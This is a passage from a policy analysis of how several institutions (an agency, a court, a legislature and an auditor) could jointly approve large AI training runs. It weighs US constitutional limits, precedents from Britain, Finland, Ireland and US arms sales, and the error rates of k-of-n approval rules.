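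Congress could also set up a specialist tribunal outside Article III, like the existing Tax Court, with technically trained judges. It might escape some of the limits on what federal judges can decide, but its members might lose their independence. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect such judges from dismissal. The majority treated in-house adjudication by agencies as executive power, and the dissenters asked why that logic would not extend to these judges. Seating an ordinary judge on the agency's board would not help much either. Early Congresses put the Chief Justice on two federal boards, and Roberts wrote that the president could have removed the Chief Justice from those boards, though not from his judgeship.

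### Prior approval and free speech

Developers might object that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, forbids the government from requiring permission at all. American courts are very suspicious of *prior restraints*, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and they have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a license to export an encryption program he had written as an academic project. An appeals court later withdrew its opinion in the case, so that opinion doesn't bind other courts.

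Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* presents both sides of the debate over whether a cap on training computation would restrict speech. Supporters of a cap can argue that it limits calculation regardless of content, much as a city may limit the volume of outdoor music if it treats all genres alike. Opponents can reply that people use generative models largely to produce text, images and music, so a cap would reduce expression on a large scale. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, so AI output deserves protection even if no person wrote it.

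That argument is strongest for finished models, because a training run gives the public nothing to read. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and the text that people use models to create, but not a model's weights, the main part of its parameters. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI development if it has enough procedural safeguards. They expect a rule requiring government approval of research itself to face much more trouble. Stopping scientists from publishing their methods would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The research team that published a revised version of the study, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as a starting point in a field outside the team's expertise, so these predictions deserve some caution.

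If they are roughly right, a scheme should license the use of chips for a particular run and not restrict papers, algorithms or small experiments. The decision also should not depend on a model's opinions. On almost any view of the law, an approving body that refused a run because the model might criticize the government would be restricting speech.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to act quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof. If judges applied the same rules to training runs, an approving body couldn't block a run by delaying its decision. The government would also have to prove that a run was dangerous, so a warrant-style law that makes the developer prove its run is safe would have to change.

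### The auditor

An auditor checks facts. It could estimate how many FLOP a planned run would use, confirm that the developer carried out the required safety tests and reported them honestly, and inspect the data center. It would need engineers, access to the developer's records, and security clearances if the tests involved knowledge of weapons. With inspectors already on site, many of the checks might take only days. An auditor has no special competence to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

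The United States already has a well-respected public auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but the Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* makes it hard to give the GAO's head, the Comptroller General, a vote on AI training. Under the 1985 deficit law at issue, the Comptroller General reviewed estimates from two budget offices and reported how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, on grounds as broad as "inefficiency". The Court reasoned that officers obey whoever can remove them, so letting the Comptroller General execute the law would let Congress execute it, which the Constitution doesn't allow.

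Justice Byron White dissented. He argued that Congress could remove the officer only for listed causes and after a hearing, and that removal would take more cooperation between the parties than an impeachment. The majority replied that Congress's power to remove the officer mattered, however good their relations were.

The Comptroller General clearly can't vote on whether a training run is safe enough, and replacing that discretionary vote with a factual certificate, such as one stating that the run will stay below 10^26 FLOP, would raise much the same problem. The law's defenders had called the budget work "ministerial and mechanical", but the Court disagreed because the Comptroller General had to make judgments about facts and interpret the statute, and the result bound the president. If the agency can't license a run without the auditor's certificate, the auditor similarly controls the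 outcome. A safer arrangement is a report that the agency or court must consider but may reject with reasons. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between investigating and informing, which may count as help to Congress, and carrying out the law.

Moving the auditor into the executive branch would avoid the *Bowsher* problem, but the president could then probably fire its head. A private auditing firm would answer to neither branch, but the developer would often pay it, and US law restricts how far Congress can hand binding power to private parties. An American auditor therefore probably can't hold an independent veto. It could still have great influence if the law required every application to the court to include its report. The judge, who can lawfully refuse approval, would then have to address the auditor's findings.

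### Parliamentary systems

Parliamentary countries have fewer of these legal obstacles, but their branches are less separate. In *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court contrasted Britain with the United States, where officials can't sit in Congress and the president doesn't answer to it. British ministers normally sit in Parliament, and the cabinet usually commands a majority in the House of Commons. Britain has no equivalent of *Chadha*, so a law could require each chamber to approve a training run by simple resolution, as the chambers already do for some regulations. But the minister in charge of the agency and the Commons majority would usually follow the same prime minister, so requiring approval from both would add little to requiring it from one, except under a minority government or a fragile coalition.

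In such a country, the law could require approval by a legislative vote that the cabinet doesn't control, such as a supermajority large enough to need opposition support or the consent of a committee with an opposition majority. Parliament could usually repeal that requirement by ordinary law, unless the constitution protected it.

Courts and auditors in other countries may also have more freedom than those in the United States. Canada's Supreme Court can answer legal questions that the government refers to it, without a lawsuit. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, whom only a vote of both chambers can remove, must authorize the release of public money from the government's main account. This authorization is close to the binding factual certificate that *Bowsher* makes difficult to issue in the United States.

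The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a single run, and they assume that the standards for approval already exist.

| Body | What it can judge | Likely speed | Expertise and secret information | How it can say yes or no in the US | What changes in a parliamentary system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Technical plan, security, test results | Weeks | Engineers and cleared staff of its own | Grants or refuses a license; the president can probably fire its leaders | A minister usually controls it |
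| Court | Whether evidence meets a legal standard | Hours for a simple application, months for a contested one | Outside experts, an opposing advocate, closed hearings | Grants or refuses an order in a real case; untested for AI training | Some courts can rule without a lawsuit |
| Legislature | How much risk the public should accept | Weeks with fast-track rules, otherwise months or never | Its own research office with cleared staff from both parties | Passes a statute or joint resolution, which the president can veto; refuses by not acting under a default ban | Can vote by simple resolution, but the cabinet usually controls the majority |
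| Auditor | Size of the run, honesty of test reports, state of the data center | Days to weeks | Inspectors with access to developers' records | Reports facts to the agency or court; probably can't hold a binding vote if Congress can remove its head | Can hold a binding certificate if the law provides for it |

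## How existing laws that require several institutions to agree have worked

Some democracies already require several institutions to agree to certain dangerous or intrusive actions. Britain does this for surveillance warrants, Finland for nuclear plants and Ireland for sending troops abroad. The United States has a much weaker requirement, which gives Congress a chance to stop large arms sales. None of these laws concerns AI training, but each has a long enough record to suggest how often a second or third institution refuses and what governments do when one does.

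### Surveillance warrants in Britain

British intelligence agencies and police forces need a warrant to intercept someone's calls and messages or to hack their devices (*equipment interference* in British law). For interception, the agency applies to a senior minister, who decides whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to what it might achieve. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally also approve the warrant before it takes effect. Officials call this the *double lock*. When the police want to hack a device, a chief constable usually takes the minister's place.

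The commissioners assess an application using the principles that courts apply when they review government decisions, so a commissioner may approve a warrant that he or she would not have issued. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to decide instead.

Refusals are very rare. In 2024 the commissioners refused one of 3,059 applications for targeted interception and eight of 3,036 for targeted equipment interference, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the office that supports the commissioners. Across all categories, they refused 13 of the approximately 7,200 applications that they had the power to refuse. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes refusals as few in 2023 and earlier years too.

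These numbers could mean that the commissioners approve nearly everything with little scrutiny, or that agencies submit only what they know a commissioner will accept. IPCO favors the second explanation and credits applicants with "a consistently high understanding of the statutory requirements", though it has some interest in thinking that its own system works.

There is some evidence that IPCO scrutinizes applications more than a count of its refusals shows. In 93 cases the commissioners asked for clarification before deciding, and in most of those the agency supplied enough information or revised the application and then got approval. Public authorities also have a lesser power to obtain communications data, such as records of who called whom, and mostly need approval only from IPCO's own staff to use it. In 2024 the staff rejected 65 of these applications outright but sent back 29,129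 for more work, about 9% of those they decided. The most common reason was that the applicant had not shown the request to be necessary.

Still, the 93 queries were only 1.3% of about 7,200 warrant applications and similar requests. Ministers and their lawyers may have stopped weak applications earlier, but IPCO's table lists only the commissioners' refusals, so we can't tell. The workload is also heavy. Since October 2024, 13 commissioners have each worked 80 days a year for IPCO. At the 2024 rate of applications, each commissioner would have to handle about seven per working day, which leaves roughly an hour per application even if they did nothing else.

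The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence either way. A better test would be to give a sample of applications to a second commissioner who didn't know the first one's decision and see how often the two disagreed. An AI scheme could include this test from the start. The approving bodies should also publish how many applications they sent back and how many the developers revised or withdrew, because the number of refusals alone would be nearly useless.

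The commissioners depend on ministers for information and money. In 2023 the then foreign secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to some documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal but did not receive the documents until September 2024. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants, also sets the budget of the commissioner's office (IPCO), and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26. IPCO warns that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. Nothing suggests that the cut was a punishment, but an AI agency shouldn't control the budget of a court or auditor that is supposed to check it.

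Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister who sees an urgent need can issue an interception warrant without a commissioner's prior approval. The minister must then inform a commissioner, who has to approve or refuse the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant stops having effect, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. Even an approved urgent warrant expires after the fifth working day unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

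In 2024, 264 of the interception warrants (about 9%) and 565 of the equipment interference warrants (about 19%) were urgent, and the second share is high for an exception. Review within three working days of the start would still suit large training runs fairly well, because a month-long run would have done only a small part of its calculations by then, and the developer could still stop it and delete the partly trained model.

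### Nuclear plants in Finland

Finland involves more institutions and consults them earlier. A company that wants to build a nuclear plant first needs a *decision-in-principle*, a ruling by the cabinet that the project is in line with the overall good of society. Before the cabinet rules, the national safety regulator, STUK, makes a preliminary safety assessment. The cabinet can't approve the project unless the municipality that would host the plant consents. A favorable decision then goes to parliament, which can uphold or overturn it but can't amend it. If parliament upholds it, the company can apply for a construction license and later an operating license, for which STUK reviews the design in detail.

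The newest Finnish reactor, Olkiluoto 3, went through all of these steps. The electricity company TVO applied in November 2000. The host municipality, Eurajoki, consented. It already had two reactors and the tax revenue that came with them. STUK found no safety reason to stop the project. The cabinet approved it in January 2002, and on May 24, 2002, parliament upheld the decision by 107 votes to 92. The Green League left the governing coalition in protest. This first stage took about 18 months. TVO received its construction license in 2005, and after long construction delays the reactor began regular production in April 2023.

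Parliament had used its power to refuse in September 1993, when it overturned an earlier cabinet's approval of a new reactor by 107 votes to 90. The cabinet can also refuse by itself, as it did in 2010 when it turned down the energy company Fortum's application for a reactor at Loviisa. Parliament could not revive that project because only favorable decisions go to parliament.

The Finnish government now wants to end parliament's vote on nuclear projects. Under a draft law described in Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*, the cabinet would decide and inform parliament through a report. The environment and climate minister, Sari Multala, defended the reform as a way to meet growing demand for electricity and improve energy security. The decision-in-principle would also become more general. For power plants with a thermal output of up to 50 megawatts, a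 ministry would make it without the full cabinet, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*.

In Estonia, by contrast, lawmakers amended a new nuclear energy bill so that parliament would also have to approve any decision to build a plant, then passed it by 63 votes to 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*. Estonia has never had a nuclear power plant, whereas Finland has run several for decades. Legislators may care more about voting on the first plant than on later ones. If so, a legislature might also insist on voting on the first very large training runs and then lose interest.

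The order of the Finnish steps is worth copying. Before the company spends heavily on a detailed design, politicians decide whether the country wants the plant at all. Engineers decide later whether the design is safe enough. A legislature could likewise approve classes of training runs in advance and leave the test results and security measures for each run to an agency and an auditor. Finnish members of parliament have little room to bargain because they can't amend the decision, but the municipality can withhold its consent until the company offers something.

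### Irish troops abroad

Ireland is militarily neutral and deploys troops mainly for peacekeeping. Its *triple lock* requires a United Nations mandate, a government decision and a vote of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. The rule applies to peacekeeping deployments of more than 12 members of the Defence Forces, according to The Journal's *Government pushes ahead with steps to scrap the Triple Lock*.

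The Irish government normally has a majority in the Dáil, so it can usually count on two of the three approvals. The third, a UN mandate, generally comes from the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Any one of them can therefore stop an Irish deployment for reasons that have nothing to do with Ireland.

Ireland stayed out of the European Union's first military mission, sent to Macedonia in 2003, because the mission lacked the kind of UN authorization that Irish law required. An earlier UN force in Macedonia had ended in 1999, when China vetoed its renewal shortly after Macedonia recognized Taiwan.

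The UN requirement can also end Ireland's part in a mission that is already under way. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported in 2026 that Ireland had withdrawn from Operation IRINI, a European naval mission against arms smuggling in the Mediterranean, because the Security Council's mandate had lapsed. Neither the Irish government nor the Dáil had to revoke its approval. Approval for a training run could lapse in the same way if one of the approving bodies had to renew it partway through and did not.

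The government is trying to remove the UN requirement. In March 2025 it approved draft proposals under which permanent members of the Security Council could no longer "veto our national sovereign decisions", in the words of the Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste secures Government approval to reform the Triple Lock* (2025). The draft would also have raised the number of troops that the government could send on a peace support operation without a Dáil vote from 12 to 50, weakening two of the three locks. The 2026 version of the bill still removes the UN mandate, according to the *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) from the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Before the bill went to the cabinet, RTÉ reported that ministers expected it to become law by the end of the year.

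Opponents, including the Social Democrats in *Government’s determination to abolish triple lock must be strongly resisted*, argue that removing the UN mandate lacks public support and would compromise Irish neutrality. A parliamentary committee didn't explicitly recommend this, but asked for safeguards if it happens. These include a formal legal review by an independent body before any deployment, according to Irish Legal News' *Oireachtas committee calls for extra safeguards in ‘triple lock’ reform bill*.

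A Chinese veto prompted by a dispute over Taiwan is a poor reason to keep Irish peacekeepers at home, but the UN mandate is the only one of the three approvals that an Irish government with a majority can't provide itself. The committee's idea might keep an outside check without the foreign vetoes, provided the government couldn't ignore the review. In an AI scheme, each approving body's reasons for refusing should relate to the training run. Designers also have to consider how each body makes decisions, because a body that requires unanimity gives every member a veto over the whole scheme.

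### American arms sales

The United States uses notify-and-wait for arms sales, meaning the president can sell weapons to a foreign government unless Congress passes a law against the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes the procedure for large sales, which begins with an informal notice to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. The committees then have 20 to 40 days to ask questions, and a member with serious concerns can place a *hold*. The State Department generally doesn't go ahead while a hold is in place, though nothing prevents it. The president then notifies Congress formally and has to wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO and five other close partners, including Israel and Japan. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the wait.

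From 1974, Congress could block an arms sale with a *concurrent resolution*, which both chambers pass but which doesn't go to the president. In 1986, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha*, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto (Congressional Research Service, *Fact Sheet*, 2022). By December 2024, members had introduced 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions against arms sales, according to the updated *Fact Sheet* (2024). None blocked a sale. One joint resolution became law, in 1985, but it only led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

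The threat of a presidential veto explains only part of this record. Only one of the 171 concurrent resolutions, which no president could veto, came to a vote in both chambers. It opposed the sale of radar planes and missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1981. The House supported it 301 to 111, but the Senate rejected it 52 to 48 after Reagan made written commitments about the sale.

In 1986 both chambers of Congress voted by more than two to one to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the most controversial item, portable Stinger missiles, from the sale. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, so the rest of the sale went ahead.

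Congress's attempt to block arms transfers in 2019 failed in a similar way. On May 24 Secretary of State Michael Pompeo declared an emergency, which let the government skip the waiting periods for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 on June 20. The House passed three of them on July 17, President Trump vetoed those three a week later, and on July 29 the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Congress took about eight weeks after the emergency declaration to send the three resolutions to the president, roughly twice as long as the longer of the waiting periods Pompeo had skipped.

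More recent attempts haven't got that far. In April 2026 the Senate voted 59 to 40 and 63 to 36 against taking up two resolutions to block arms sales to Israel, according to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). The Senate's special rules let supporters force such a vote, but the House has no equivalent way to get a resolution out of committee. In December 2025 four representatives introduced the *Arms Sale Oversight Act* (2025) to change the House's procedure.

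Congress has had more influence through bargaining. It extracted the commitments of 1981 and the removal of the Stingers in 1986, and the Congressional Research Service thinks congressional opposition may have dissuaded presidents from proposing some sales. But this informal influence depends on the president respecting it. In 2025 the president went ahead with transfers to the UAE despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* criticizes that decision.

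Presidents have also used the emergency exception more often since 2019. The Biden administration invoked it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and twice for Israel in December 2023, and the second Trump administration invoked it for Israel in February 2025. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the State Department skipped congressional review of a nearly $660 million arms sale to Israel, and then of at least $16.5 billion in sales to the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*. In May it did the same for over $8.6 billion in sales to four Middle Eastern allies, according to The Express Tribune's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6b* (2026).

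The administration argues that partners at war need the weapons urgently. Meeks replies that only one of the cases in a batch worth over $25 billion included anything ready for immediate export (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks calls out Trump admin for abusing emergency authorities*). He is a partisan critic, but Responsible Statecraft, whose publisher is also skeptical of US military interventions, notes that nearly all the sales announcements indicated that contractors still had to make the weapons. Some of the bombs for Israel did come from existing stock. A wait of 15 or 30 days makes little difference for unbuilt weapons, so it's hard to see the emergency as the main reason for skipping review. An AI agency with a similar exception could call a training run urgent because a foreign rival was catching up, and could probably say that about every run.

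### Who refuses and what happens if nobody decides

| System | Who refuses in practice | How long it takes | If nobody decides | What is changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British warrants | Commissioners, 13 times in 2024 | Up to three working days to review an urgent warrant | No warrant; an urgent one expires after five working days | Fewer commissioners and a smaller budget |
| Finnish nuclear plants | Parliament in 1993, the cabinet in 2010 | About 18 months for Olkiluoto 3's decision-in-principle | No plant | Draft law would end parliament's vote |
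| Irish deployments | The Security Council, by veto or by letting a mandate lapse | Depends on the Security Council | No deployment | Bill would remove the UN requirement |
| American arms sales | Congress never has; holds cause delays | 15 or 30 days, after 20 to 40 days of informal review | The sale goes ahead | More frequent emergency waivers |

Britain's 13 refusals in a year and Congress's record of none probably have different causes. In Britain, a commissioner's refusal stops a warrant unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner overrules it, and there is no sign that commissioners wanted to refuse many more. In the United States, majorities in both chambers voted against arms sales in 1986 and 2019 but couldn't stop them, so careful applications can't explain Congress's record. If Congress had to pass a law approving each sale, as Finland's parliament has to uphold the approval of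 each nuclear plant, those majorities would have been enough to refuse.

In all four systems, however, the executive can refuse alone. A British minister can turn down a warrant, the Finnish cabinet can reject a nuclear plant, the Irish government can keep its troops at home, and the American president can decline to sell weapons. The other institutions have no ordinary way to override these refusals. The four laws therefore make wrongful approval harder but do almost nothing to prevent wrongful refusal by the executive. This matters less where the government is the one that wants to act, as in Britain, Ireland and most of the American cases. But AI developers are private companies, like TVO and Fortum in Finland, and a president might well want to stop a rival's training run. A law copied from any of these four would still allow the president to do so.

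Institutions that refuse approval also seem to attract attempts to remove them. Ireland's government wants to drop the UN requirement because of the Security Council's vetoes, and Finland's wants to drop the requirement for a vote by parliament, which once overturned a cabinet decision. Britain's commissioners, who refuse almost nothing, remain in the law, though with slightly less funding. Four countries aren't enough to establish a pattern, and Finland's parliament last used its power in 1993, so energy policy is probably a better explanation there. Even so, the designer of an AI scheme should expect the most pressure on whichever body refuses most often, and shouldn't let a simple majority remove it.

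All of these laws deal with things that change much more slowly than AI. A reactor design is still largely the same after 18 months of review, whereas an AI developer that waited that long would probably want to train a different model with different methods and newer chips. The British procedure is fast enough, but its commissioners apply a stable legal test to types of intrusion they have seen thousands of times. A body approving frontier training runs would have far fewer cases to learn from, and what it learned from one could be out of date within months.

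## Choosing how many approvals are needed

In Britain, Finland, Ireland and the United States, the executive can refuse alone because the law requires its agreement. A *k-of-n rule* lets a training run start once any k of the n approving bodies agree, so no single body can block it unless k equals n, which is a *unanimity rule*.

### Why a scheme needs at least three bodies

If a training run needs approval from k of n bodies, k must be at least 2 to prevent any one body from authorizing a run alone. To prevent any one body from blocking a run alone, k must be at most n − 1, so that the other bodies can supply enough approvals. Both conditions hold when 2 ≤ k ≤ n − 1, which requires n to be at least 3.

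A two-body scheme therefore can't meet both conditions, whether it requires one approval or both. Nor can a unanimity rule with any number of bodies, because k is then larger than n − 1. With three bodies, only a two-of-three rule meets both conditions. With four, requiring either two or three approvals meets them.

More bodies are needed if several of them might act together. To prevent any group of c bodies from authorizing a run, the number of required approvals, k, must be at least c + 1. To prevent such a group from blocking a run, at least k other bodies must remain, so the total number of bodies, n, must be at least 2c + 1. Protection against any pair therefore takes five bodies and three approvals. The United States might struggle to supply even three separate bodies, since an American auditor probably can't hold a binding vote and the president can veto a statute in which Congress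 approves a run.

### How often honest bodies get it wrong

Let p be the chance that a body approves a dangerous run and q the chance that it refuses a good one, and suppose that the bodies make these errors independently. A wrongful approval takes at least k mistaken approvals. A wrongful refusal takes at least n − k + 1 mistaken refusals, because only then do fewer than k approvals remain. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i bodies out of n, the chances are:

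- Wrongful approval = the sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from k to n
- Wrongful refusal = the sum of C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i), for i from n − k + 1 to n

As an illustration, if p and q are both 10%, a single body makes each error 10% of the time. Nobody has measured how often such bodies would err. Requiring three of three approvals lowers wrongful approval to 0.1^3, or 0.1%, but raises wrongful refusal to 1 − 0.9^3, or 27.1%. With two of three, the rate of both errors is 3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3, or 2.8%. With three of four, wrongful approval is 4 × 0.1^3 × 0.9 + 0.1^4, or 0.37%, and wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.9^4 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3, or 5.2%.

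The best rule depends on what share of applications are dangerous and how much harm each kind of error does. Requiring all three approvals instead of two of three cuts the rate of wrongful approvals by 2.7 percentage points but raises the rate of wrongful refusals by 24.3 points. If half of all applications were dangerous, the change would reduce total harm only if a wrongful approval did more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If one in ten were dangerous, a wrongful approval would have to do more than 81 times as much harm.

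Adding a fourth body and requiring three approvals increases caution with far fewer wrongful refusals than unanimity would cause. Compared with requiring two approvals from three bodies, it lowers the rate of wrongful approvals and raises the rate of wrongful refusals by the same 2.4 percentage points. If one application in ten is dangerous, the change is therefore worthwhile when a wrongful approval does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Someone who thinks that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe may put that ratio far above 81, which would make unanimity a reasonable choice for them, although it still gives every body a veto.

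These figures assume that the bodies are equally competent, which is optimistic. Suppose the agency errs 5% of the time, while the court and the legislature, which know less about machine learning, err 30% of the time. Requiring two of three approvals would then let through 11.1% of dangerous runs, more than twice as many as the agency would approve alone. So if the agency is expert and honest, adding less competent bodies can make decisions worse. The case for dividing the veto has to rest mainly on the danger that the agency won't stay honest.

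### The unilateralist's curse

The high refusal rate under unanimity is an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In the basic case, each of several people can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific discovery. All of them want the common good, but each may misjudge whether the step would serve it. If the step would do harm and each of N people independently has a chance p of taking it anyway, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows.

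In the model, errors follow a bell curve. If a step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of judging it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

Vetoes produce the same curse in reverse. Bostrom and his coauthors give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed. If four honest bodies all had to approve an AI training run whose true value was one standard deviation above zero, each would judge it harmful about 16% of the time, and at least one would block it about half the time. Adding another honest, competent body would make a mistaken veto more likely.

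A majority vote largely removes the curse, because the outcome then follows the middle estimate rather than the most extreme one. In the five-person version of the model, majority voting did nearly as well as people who knew the true value. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a remedy that needs no vote, in which each member of the group asks how good the step would be if everyone else disagreed with them, since their own choice decides the matter only in that case. A body with a veto would reason that its refusal matters only when all the others have approved, and that their approval is evidence that it has made a mistake.

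This reasoning is sound for an individual but makes a poor instruction for an approving body. A judge who finds that an application fails the legal standard shouldn't grant it because the agency liked it. If all the bodies discounted their doubts this way, they might approve a run that every one of them doubted. Setting k below n limits the curse without requiring anyone to vote against their own findings.

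A three-of-four rule lets the other bodies overrule a lone objector, who is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Similarly, an auditor who found that a developer had falsified its safety tests could be outvoted by three bodies that had never examined them. The auditor should therefore give its findings to the other bodies before they vote. They should still reach their decisions separately, because a body that copies another's conclusion provides no additional check.

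### When someone captures a body

Suppose each honest body mistakenly approves a dangerous run 10% of the time, and a faction captures one body, which then approves every run. If two of three bodies must approve, a dangerous run needs only one mistaken approval from the two honest bodies, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. That is worse than relying on a single honest body, but much better than relying on the captured one alone. If three of four must approve, at least two of the three honest bodies have to err, and the chance is 2.8%.

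If one captured body refuses every run, a three-of-four rule requires all three honest bodies to approve, and 27.1% of good runs are wrongly refused. The table uses the same 10% error rates for the honest bodies.

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval if one body always approves | Wrongful refusal if one body always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
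| Two of two | 1% | 19% | 10% | 100% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% | 19% |
| Two of four | 5.2% | 0.37% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Three of four | 0.37% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The calculations so far treat the honest bodies as independent. Suppose instead that 5% of the time one person controls every body and wants a dangerous run to go ahead. No approval rule can then bring the rate of wrongful approval below 5%, because that person can make every body approve. If the bodies otherwise err independently 10% of the time, the rate is 7.7% when two of three must approve, 5.4% for three of four and 5.1% for three of three. Requiring three of three instead of two of three therefore cuts wrongful approvals by only about a third, whereas it would cut them by a factor of 28 without the shared control.

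Shared evidence can cause the same problem without any plot. If a developer's misleading test report fooled all the bodies 5% of the time, the floor would again be 5%. Collecting some evidence independently might therefore reduce errors more than adding another vote.

### Parties that unite the branches

In the United States, political parties are the most obvious way for one person to influence several branches at once. James Madison expected ambition in one branch to check ambition in another. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 Harvard Law Review article by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argued that "the truth is closer to the opposite". As NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* summarizes it, when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress's interest in its own power is too weak to make it a real check. One party had controlled both more often than not since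 1832.

Levinson and Pildes didn't expect the courts to make up for this. Judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress authorized it or silently accepted it. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court held that Congress's 2001 authorization of military force was enough to justify military detentions. They concluded that strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary". Courts might defer less if a statute gave them their own test to apply to each training run, but a Congress that wanted a run to go ahead could loosen that test.

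If one party controls the agency and the legislature under a three-of-four rule, it can block any run because only two other approvals are available. It can also get a dangerous run approved if either the court or the auditor wrongly approves it, which happens 19% of the time if each has a 10% error rate. The protection would change with elections even if the law stayed the same. It would have been weaker in the autumn of 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and Congress, than under the incoming Democratic majority.

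New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports its thesis with the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, which all took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. But a few famous cases can't show how often Congress restrains a president in less visible ways.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the article important but thought its thesis might be overstated in places. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) argues that scholars who stress fights between parties underestimate the constitutional importance of fights within them. The arms-sale votes of 1986 and 2019 give this some support, because both times a Republican Senate opposed a Republican president, though without enough votes to override his veto. Party loyalty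 therefore varies in strength, and a designer should expect the branches' errors to be correlated, but not perfectly.

Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party oversight tools of its own, such as the power to subpoena witnesses. In an AI approval scheme, the minority could use that power to obtain the evidence behind a training application even if it had no vote on whether to approve it.

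### Counting veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis counts a system's actual decision-makers by identifying its *veto players*, the people or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo (*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, 2000). He first lists the institutions that the constitution names. If a stable majority runs an institution, he replaces the institution with the parties in that majority. He then removes any player whose preferences make no difference to the result.

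A player can have a veto that makes no difference to which policies pass. Suppose the possible policies are points on a map, and each player has a favorite point and accepts only changes that bring policy closer to it. A change can pass only if it lies where all the players' acceptable areas overlap, which Tsebelis calls the *winset*. If one player's favorite point lies between those of two others, that player will accept any change they both accept. Its veto then has no effect, and the other two are said to *absorb* it.

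Under this *absorption rule*, a disciplined party that held the House, the Senate and the presidency would count as a single veto player. Tsebelis cautions that American parties aren't that disciplined. In 1993 and 1994, when one party held all three institutions, the institutions' preferences were close but not identical. He also points out that important laws needed some support from the other party because ending debate in the Senate took a three-fifths vote. This safeguard lasts only as long as the Senate keeps the three-fifths requirement.

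The k-of-n constraint should apply to the number of bodies that decide independently. If the same party runs the agency and the legislature and chose the auditor, a scheme with four approving bodies may have only two independent decision-makers. Requiring one approval would then let either of them authorize training alone, and requiring two would let either block it alone.

When k is less than n, no single body is what Tsebelis calls a veto player, because the others can approve without it. He expects this to make change easier and cites the European Union. Its governments decided unanimously in practice until the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in 1987. They then passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. The new rule probably explains only part of this, since the governments adopted it because they wanted a single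 market.

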